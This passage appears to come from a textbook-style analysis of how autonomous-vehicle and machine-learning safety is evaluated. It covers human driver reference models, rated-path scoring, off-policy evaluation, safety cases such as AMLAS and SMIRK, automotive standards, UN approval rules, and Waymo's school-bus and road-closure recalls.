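Scanlon and colleagues first released the study in 2022 and published it through the engineering society SAE in April 2026. They report that Waymo's software had a lower injury risk than the human model in every simulated event. The model therefore can't have prevented any crash that Waymo's software didn't, so the two differed in whether they prevented a crash in only two cases. If each were equally likely to do better in a given case, Waymo's software would do better in both a quarter of the time.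 The results also apply to software from 2022, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. In wider tests on simulated conflicts, Waymo (2022) reported that its software was comparable to the model or better.

The comparison covers only the last moments before a crash, because the human model starts with whatever speed and position Waymo's software had chosen. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h when an obstacle appears 25 metres ahead, a human model that reacts after one second and brakes as described hits the obstacle at about 23 km/h. Software that reacts after 0.7 seconds and brakes equally hard stops in time. But a careful driver might have approached that spot at 30 km/h, slowly enough to stop even with a one-second reaction. In that case, the software was driving too fast even though it did better than the human model.

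United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, makes a similar comparison part of the law. It requires that the system not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation uses a simulation of a skilled and attentive human driver to determine which collisions are preventable. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the regulation describes two models of such a driver. One reacts after a set time, and the other uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of danger.

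In a simple version of the reaction-time model, a car cuts in at a distance d, and the car behind is approaching it at a relative speed u. The driver reacts after t seconds and brakes at b, while the car in front keeps its speed. The collision is preventable if

d > ut + u² ÷ 2b

With u at 10 metres per second, b at 7 metres per second squared and a reaction time of one second, the limit is 17.1 metres. A reaction time of 0.7 seconds lowers it to 14.1 metres. A crash after a cut-in at 15 metres would therefore count against the system if the assumed reaction time were 0.7 seconds, but not if it were one second. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* finds that results also depend on how testers describe the scenarios in numbers and on what they count as a pass.

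Scanlon and colleagues object to fixed reaction times because people react at different speeds in different situations, and it often isn't clear when to start timing. But NIEON required people to mark by hand when the danger began. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a successor, Reference Driver (ReD), which is fully automatic and can also slow down before a conflict develops.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver that estimates another vehicle's distance and speed from how large it looks and how fast its apparent size grows. The simulated driver then predicts several paths for that vehicle, assuming at first that the other driver will follow the rules of the road. Each time step that goes worse than expected adds to a running total of surprise, and when the total reaches a threshold,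 the simulated driver makes a new plan.

The researchers set the model's parameters by hand, using data on how people responded to a car braking ahead and to an oncoming car crossing into their lane. With the same settings, the model also closely matched how people responded to a car that turned into their path without giving way. This is good evidence that the model describes people well, but it doesn't show that people's responses are a high enough standard for a machine, which may have sensors on all sides and react faster.

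### Asking people to rate the choices

Developers often score a driving network by how far its planned path is from the one the recorded driver took. This works poorly when there are several good options. If a sofa is lying in the road and the recorded driver steered around it, a network that stops safely will get a bad score.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a Waymo dataset that uses human ratings instead. It has 4,021 recordings of rare situations, each 20 seconds long. For each recording, a trained rater picks three varied five-second paths, at least one of them good, from computer-generated candidates. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more if a path has several faults.

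To score a new path, a program compares it with the three rated ones after three seconds and after five. If a rated path has r points, the new one gets

r × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where d is the distance between the two paths divided by the distance allowed, either lengthways or sideways, whichever is worse. At 40 km/h or more, the path may be 4 metres off lengthways and 1 metre off sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres off after five. For example, a path that is 9 metres behind a 10-point path after five seconds has a d of 1.25 and gets 5.6 points. The program takes the best match among the three paths and averages the two times. No path scores below 4.

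Across 19 entries to a public competition, the ratings score was only loosely related to distance from the recorded path. A network called WayNet had one of the smallest distances but a much lower ratings score than most, while one called HMVLM had a high ratings score despite a relatively large distance.

The ratings solve the problem of the network that stops for the sofa but create others. A path 0.9 metres closer to the sofa than the 10-point path is within the allowed distance, so it also gets 10 points, even if the car would hit the sofa. A path better than all three rated ones gets only 4 points if it is far from them, the same score as a path into oncoming traffic. Under the basic deductions, a path whose only fault is a safety violation gets 8 points, which is above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe path.

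Raters also have hindsight, because they can see what the other road users did next. They may rate a path highly even though it passed close to a cyclist, because the cyclist happened not to swerve.

### Using data from an old policy

A developer with a new policy may already have thousands of recorded trips under an old one. Off-policy evaluation uses those trips to estimate how well the new policy would do. It gives more weight to trips on which the old policy happened to act as the new one would:

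V = (1/n) × Σ wᵢGᵢ

Here n is the number of trips and Gᵢ is the result of trip i. The weight wᵢ is the probability that the new policy would have made the decisions on that trip, divided by the probability that the old policy would have. The weights work like those for oversampled traffic scenarios, but they correct for the system's own choices.

Suppose the old policy sends a robot through a corridor on 80% of trips and across a yard on 20%. The new policy reverses these figures. In 100 recorded trips, the robot was on time for 60 of the 80 through the corridor and 18 of the 20 across the yard. A corridor trip has a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, and a yard trip has a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. The estimate for the new policy is

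(60 × 0.25 + 18 × 4) ÷ 100 = 0.87

or 87% on time, compared with 78% under the old policy. The robot didn't have to make a single new trip, but the estimate is imprecise because it depends mostly on 20 trips across the yard. Its typical error is about 15 percentage points. If the robot had made 100 trips under the new policy, the error would have been about 3.

When a trip involves several decisions, its weight is the product of their weights, as in simulated traffic. If each trip has ten such choices, the new policy typically picks the yard eight times, but the old policy picks it eight or more times on only about one trip in 13,000. A typical recorded trip has a weight of 0.00024, so most sets of 100 trips would give an estimate near zero.

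*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) weights each step separately instead of multiplying the weights. Each weight reflects how much more often the new policy would be in that situation and take that action than the old policy. But estimating those frequencies from the old policy's data is difficult. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) show that such methods don't always reduce the error for trips of limited length, and work out conditions under which they do.

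No weighting can make up for missing data on actions that the old policy never took. If the old software always waited behind a stopped bus, its recordings can't show what happens when the new software overtakes one.

### Does it have to be the best?

A car that drives at 15 km/h on a road with a limit of 50 can do well on all of these tests. If the only objective is to avoid collisions, a long search may find nothing better. Removing other cars causes no new crashes. The human model also starts at 15 km/h, so it has little chance of doing better in an emergency. Raters deduct a point for inefficiency and give the car 9 out of 10. An estimate from old data is also excellent if it counts only crashes. A good result on any of these tests means that nobody found a better plan, that the car beat a particular reference, or that people liked its choice among a few, so the car may still be far from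 the best.

Many people would say that not knowing the best solution doesn't matter, because a system only has to be good enough. Steinmetz and colleagues distinguish "must-have" objectives, such as avoiding failure, from objectives such as short travel times, where a learned policy can't be expected to be optimal. Their ball-carrying network met every must-have objective, even though 90% of its plans were longer than necessary. Regulation 157 also requires only the performance of a competent driver, not a perfect one. Waiting for the best system would also mean going without a good one, which would save about 11 lives over 5 billion miles if its death rate were 20% below the human rate.

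The argument for a stricter standard than human driving is that a human standard permits crashes a machine could avoid. If the reference driver needs 17 metres to respond safely when another vehicle cuts in, and the automated car needs only 14, the car can crash after a cut-in at 15 metres and still meet the standard, even though it could have avoided the crash. A comparison of averages can also hide a deadly fault, such as a warning sign that the system always misreads. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish a positive risk balance, which means doing less harm than human drivers overall, from the absence of unreasonable risk, which testers assess event by event.

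A minimum standard for the must-have objectives is more practical than requiring the best action everywhere, which would be pointless because nobody could check it. But meeting the minimum isn't always enough. If a fair search shows that a car could have used the information and time it had to avoid hitting someone, the developer knows about a fault that can kill and should fix it, even if the car is safer than human drivers on average. Fixing a delivery route that is three minutes too long is less urgent.

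## Who declares a system fit for first deployment, and on what evidence?

After testing, the developer of a self-driving car may have a detection rate from labelled recordings, a proof about braking, a crash rate from a simulator and a comparison with a model of a human driver. Each result holds under its own conditions, and the results may conflict. No known formula turns them into a yes-or-no decision about deployment. In industries where failures kill people, engineers usually write an argument that the system is safe enough, and someone with the authority to decide accepts or rejects it.

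### Claims, evidence and the step between them

Engineers call this argument a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS; Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them.

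Suppose the claim is that a car's detector finds pedestrians at night, and the evidence is that it found 97% of 5,000 pedestrians in night-time recordings. The argument needs reasons to believe that the recordings resemble the conditions the car will drive in at night, and that 97% is enough. If the recordings all come from well-lit streets, the 97% figure is still correct, but it doesn't support the claim.

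Safety cases come from fields such as rail and nuclear power, where engineers build to a precise specification and can identify hazards systematically. Lee and colleagues explain that this is harder with AI because developers find out what a network can do only after training it, and they often have no stable ground truth to score it against. A supplier may also change the network after the assessment.

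Another weakness of safety cases, for AI or anything else, is that the people who write them usually want to release the system and may stop looking once they have evidence that supports the claim. A safety case is therefore more credible if someone with no stake in the release has tried to find flaws in it.

### One claim, from the brakes to the test data

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learned component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies it to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator, and publishes the complete case.

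When SMIRK's radar detects something that the car will hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network then rejects images that look unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake hard for something it has misread. Borg and colleagues call this second check a safety cage. They followed the six stages of AMLAS:

1. They set the scope. The car must brake if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian. The top claim is that the pedestrian detector meets its share of this requirement in the stated conditions, which are a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h.
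2. They turned the requirement into numbers that a tester can measure, such as a limit on the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres.
3. They generated the data. The simulator produced 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and 100 with shapes such as cones and cubes. They kept the figures for training separate from those for testing.
4. They trained the detector and tested it during development.
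5. They tested it again, independently of the development work, on three figures that nobody had used before.
6. They put the detector into the complete simulated car and checked whether the car braked.

The table gives the main results of the fifth stage.

| Requirement | Limit in the test | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
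| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per 100 images within 80 m | at most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the detector with its safety cage meets every requirement. Because they published everything, an outsider can check this conclusion, and the last row contains a mistake. The requirement is that in 99% of runs of five images, the detector misses a pedestrian at most once. That allows two or more misses in only 1% of runs, but the test allowed 3%. The result was 2.3%, so the detector passed the test without meeting the requirement.

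The safety cage cut false alarms within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it also raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, which the pass marks don't show. All of the extra misses were within 50 metres of the car, where there is least time to brake. About 92% of them were images of a single figure, a male construction worker. No figure in the training data wore work clothes, so the cage probably rejected the worker as unfamiliar, and a real car with this fault would be worst at braking for road workers.

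In the sixth stage, SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios but still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away was running towards a car travelling at 58 km/h. The detector worked correctly in that scenario, but a claim about perception can't cover whether the car should have been going that fast.

AMLAS also assumes that the requirements given to the component are the right ones. Hawkins and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and the safety case for the whole vehicle has to support it. They warn of a "semantic gap" between what people want from a system and what its written requirements specify. For example, SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so its top claim could be true of a car that drives over someone lying in the road.

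### Claims about choices

AMLAS is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples, so it suits detectors better than policies. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to networks that learn to act by trial and error.

Some newer driving networks also take instructions in ordinary language. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for one of them, SimLingo. A passenger might tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it, so the safety case needs a claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions. It also needs a claim that the car carries out safe ones, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first claim.

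Yu and colleagues divide both claims by situation, such as overtaking, reversing or waiting at an intersection. This makes each claim easier to test, but the same instruction can be safe or dangerous within one situation. "Overtake" is safe on an empty road but deadly when a lorry is approaching. Someone still has to define when an instruction becomes dangerous. The evidence for SimLingo comes from a simulator.

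### What the standards require

Three automotive standards describe what such a case should contain. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as the functional insufficiency Koopman described at Cruise. In Borg and colleagues' summary, based on a draft of the standard, the developer first looks for conditions that could make the system behave dangerously. The developer then tests the system in known hazardous scenarios, searches for unknown ones, and estimates how likely the car is to meet those that remain. For perception, this means asking which scenes the system could misread even with every sensor working.

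UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle, including an argument that the perception system's object categories cover what the vehicle will encounter. Uber's 2018 software had a category for pedestrians but did not account for jaywalkers, so a reviewer would also have to check how the software handles objects in each category.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is meant to help developers build a convincing claim that no unreasonable risk remains. Developers must trace each requirement on the AI back to the vehicle's safety requirements or to a possible cause of error. They must also analyse their datasets for gaps and tell the vehicle's other engineers about conditions in which the AI falls short.

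Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example with stop signs. As Pai did for taxiing aircraft, the engineers work back from a safety target, here the number of signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They conclude that the network must detect stop signs in the right place in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections and position errors.

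Hawkins then combines all three into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and says someone must justify this threshold. Justifying it will be difficult because a sign missed at 80 metres lowers the score as much as one missed at 20.

The network also has to reach 0.90 in different kinds of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and with signs that are partly hidden or damaged. Hawkins's short list of these conditions has 1,728 combinations. The example dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign. That is roughly 1,200 images per class, or less than one per combination. The engineers fill gaps with artificial rain, fog and glare, so part of the evidence depends on how closely these match real conditions.

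None of the three standards sets a detection rate that every car must reach. Each maker chooses its own rate and defends it, which is sensible because the right rate depends heavily on the rest of the vehicle. But this means a passenger can learn little from "meets ISO/PAS 8800" about how often the car misses a stop sign.

### The maker's own signature

In the United States, carmakers certify that their new models meet the federal safety standards. They don't need federal approval before selling a model, but the regulator, NHTSA, can check compliance afterwards.

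A regulator can start checking a manufacturer's certification as soon as a vehicle enters service. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, robotaxis that have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had told NHTSA that it certified them as meeting all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day, putting the number of vehicles at an estimated 1,000 (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency will examine the process and technical data behind the certification, and how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

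That last point matters because many of the standards assume a human driver. A maker could argue, for example, that a standard for the position of the brake pedal doesn't apply to a car without a pedal. Whether or not NHTSA accepts Tesla's reasoning, its decision would not establish whether the Cybercab interprets a street correctly. The notice concerns certification and "related issues" and does not mention any test of the car's perception.

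The case for self-certification is that the maker knows the system best, and a regulator that had to examine every software release would delay safe ones as well as dangerous ones. But outsiders may not examine the evidence until passengers are already in the car or people have been hurt, as in Tesla's reduced-visibility crashes.

### Approval before sale

The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

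Two sets of rules lead to different decision-makers. The first is a UN Regulation on vehicle approval, which covers cars, buses, lorries and other vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. In countries that apply it, including those of the European Union, a public authority must approve the driving system before the vehicle goes on sale. The second is a Global Technical Regulation. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis from before the vote, explains that each country must bring it into force through its own rule-making. China and the United States were among the markets that endorsed it, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). The United States can therefore support the regulation and still let makers certify their own systems.

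The technical regulation requires makers to run an audited safety management system, carry out credible tests, and provide structured evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor and report on its performance in service. UN News (2026) adds that test environments, including simulators, must meet strict criteria for credibility. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the January draft set the standard at a "competent and careful human driver". In March, Japan's representative told the UN forum that both drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

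Prior approval thus means that someone other than the maker also reviews the evidence, but most of that evidence still comes from the maker. A careful assessor of SMIRK could have found the wrong limit in the test, because both numbers are in the documents. An assessor would find it much harder to notice a situation the maker never thought of, because the documents would not mention it. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

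The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has to approve an aircraft design before it enters service. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist a crew or work alongside one, but not systems that replace the crew. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training data represent those conditions. It is easier to show that a system is fit for deployment if a pilot can overrule it, provided that the pilot has time to notice its errors.

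### A trial with 106,000 women

Medical researchers can sometimes measure the outcome itself. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, they randomly assigned each woman's mammograms either to radiologists supported by AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms.

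The researchers could calculate these percentages because some of the missed cancers were diagnosed later. A cancer counted as a probable miss if it was diagnosed after a clear mammogram but before the woman's next screening. These diagnoses were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Random assignment avoids the disputes over benchmarks that arise with robotaxi figures. The two groups of women were alike on average, so the researchers did not have to adjust for differences between them, as robotaxi studies do for newer cars or easier streets. The researchers also didn't need to know how the AI interprets an image.

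A robotaxi company can't easily copy this design. Breast cancer is common enough for a trial of 106,000 women to count cases, but detecting a difference in road deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Because radiologists stayed involved, the trial measured how well they do with AI support, not how well the AI would do alone. A trial is also a first deployment, so before this one began, somebody had to judge from weaker evidence that the AI was safe enough to use on about half of the women.

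### Waymo's decision and its record

Waymo decides for itself when a new version of its software is ready, although states such as California can restrict where its cars drive. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), a paper by Waymo's safety staff, treats the decision as a judgement about the risk that remains in a release. The criteria include collision-avoidance tests, predicted crash rates and compliance with traffic rules.

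The crash record since then is good. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with a human benchmark and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Waymo had driven almost five times that distance by mid-2026, and in November it again said its cars do better than comparable human drivers and drastically reduce crashes with injuries. The company's own staff made the comparison, and it is open to Koopman's objection about newer cars and Reimer's about constant software changes. Correcting for these problems could shrink the advantage, but the correction would have to be very large to remove it.

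Over the same period, Waymo's cars repeatedly misread or mishandled two kinds of scene. The first was a stopped school bus. US traffic law generally requires drivers to wait while a bus shows flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped, then drove past. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which the car moved off while a student was crossing the road. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

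NHTSA began a preliminary investigation in October 2025. Waymo said it had installed new software in all affected cars by mid-November, and in December it filed a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles.

The second kind of scene was a closed road. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. In June the company recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The closure near Burlingame followed in November, and California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide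 and, on 19 November, filed another recall because its cars could enter a closed lane and keep driving in it.

Waymo described the circumstances of the closed-lane incidents as unusual. Claims Journal reports that the company was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. It isn't public whether the June and November failures had the same cause. If they did, the June fix was incomplete; otherwise, the software had at least two faults in how it handled road closures.

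### Few crashes and many passed buses

Waymo's low crash rate does not contradict the school-bus violations, because one is a rate per mile and the other concerns a rare kind of encounter. Here is an invented fleet that drives 100 million miles:

| | Human drivers | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Reported injuries from all other causes | 77 | 15 |
| Stopped school buses encountered | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Buses passed illegally | 10 | 100 |
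| Injuries from passing buses, at 1 in 200 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The fleet is ten times worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses, but its overall injury rate is about 80% lower than theirs. Even if it passed every bus illegally, those violations would cause about 50 injuries, bringing its total to 65, and it would still look safer than human drivers on average.

A crash also depends on what other people do. When a car illegally passes a bus, a child may be looking the other way or may see the car and step back. The software made the same error in both cases, but neither adds to the injury statistics. Violations are therefore a better measure than injuries of whether the system read the scene correctly, and they appear much sooner.

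This limits what a crash rate can support in a safety case. It is good evidence that the fleet causes fewer injuries than human drivers would, but almost no evidence that the car waits for school buses. That claim needs its own tests, with a separate count of buses encountered. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies are investigating. Whatever the investigations find, Waymo could not have learned beforehand from its overall crash rate how its cars behave around schools.

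Fixing the fault raises the same problem. If engineers replay 20 recorded violations and the new software waits every time, they have shown only that it handles those 20 scenes. Software that still passes one bus in 100 has an 82% chance of getting through 20 new encounters without a violation. By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that it passes fewer than one bus in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation. At the invented fleet's rate of one bus every 10,000 miles, that is 30 million miles of driving.

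Engineers could stage 3,000 stops on a closed road much faster, as long as they varied the street, the light, the traffic and the position of the bus. They would also have to vary how long the car waits, because some of the Waymo cars stopped at first. A test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded those as successes.

Waymo gave mid-November 2025 as the date by which every affected car had the new software. To tell whether the fix worked, the company also needed to know how many stopped buses the updated cars encountered and how many of those they passed.
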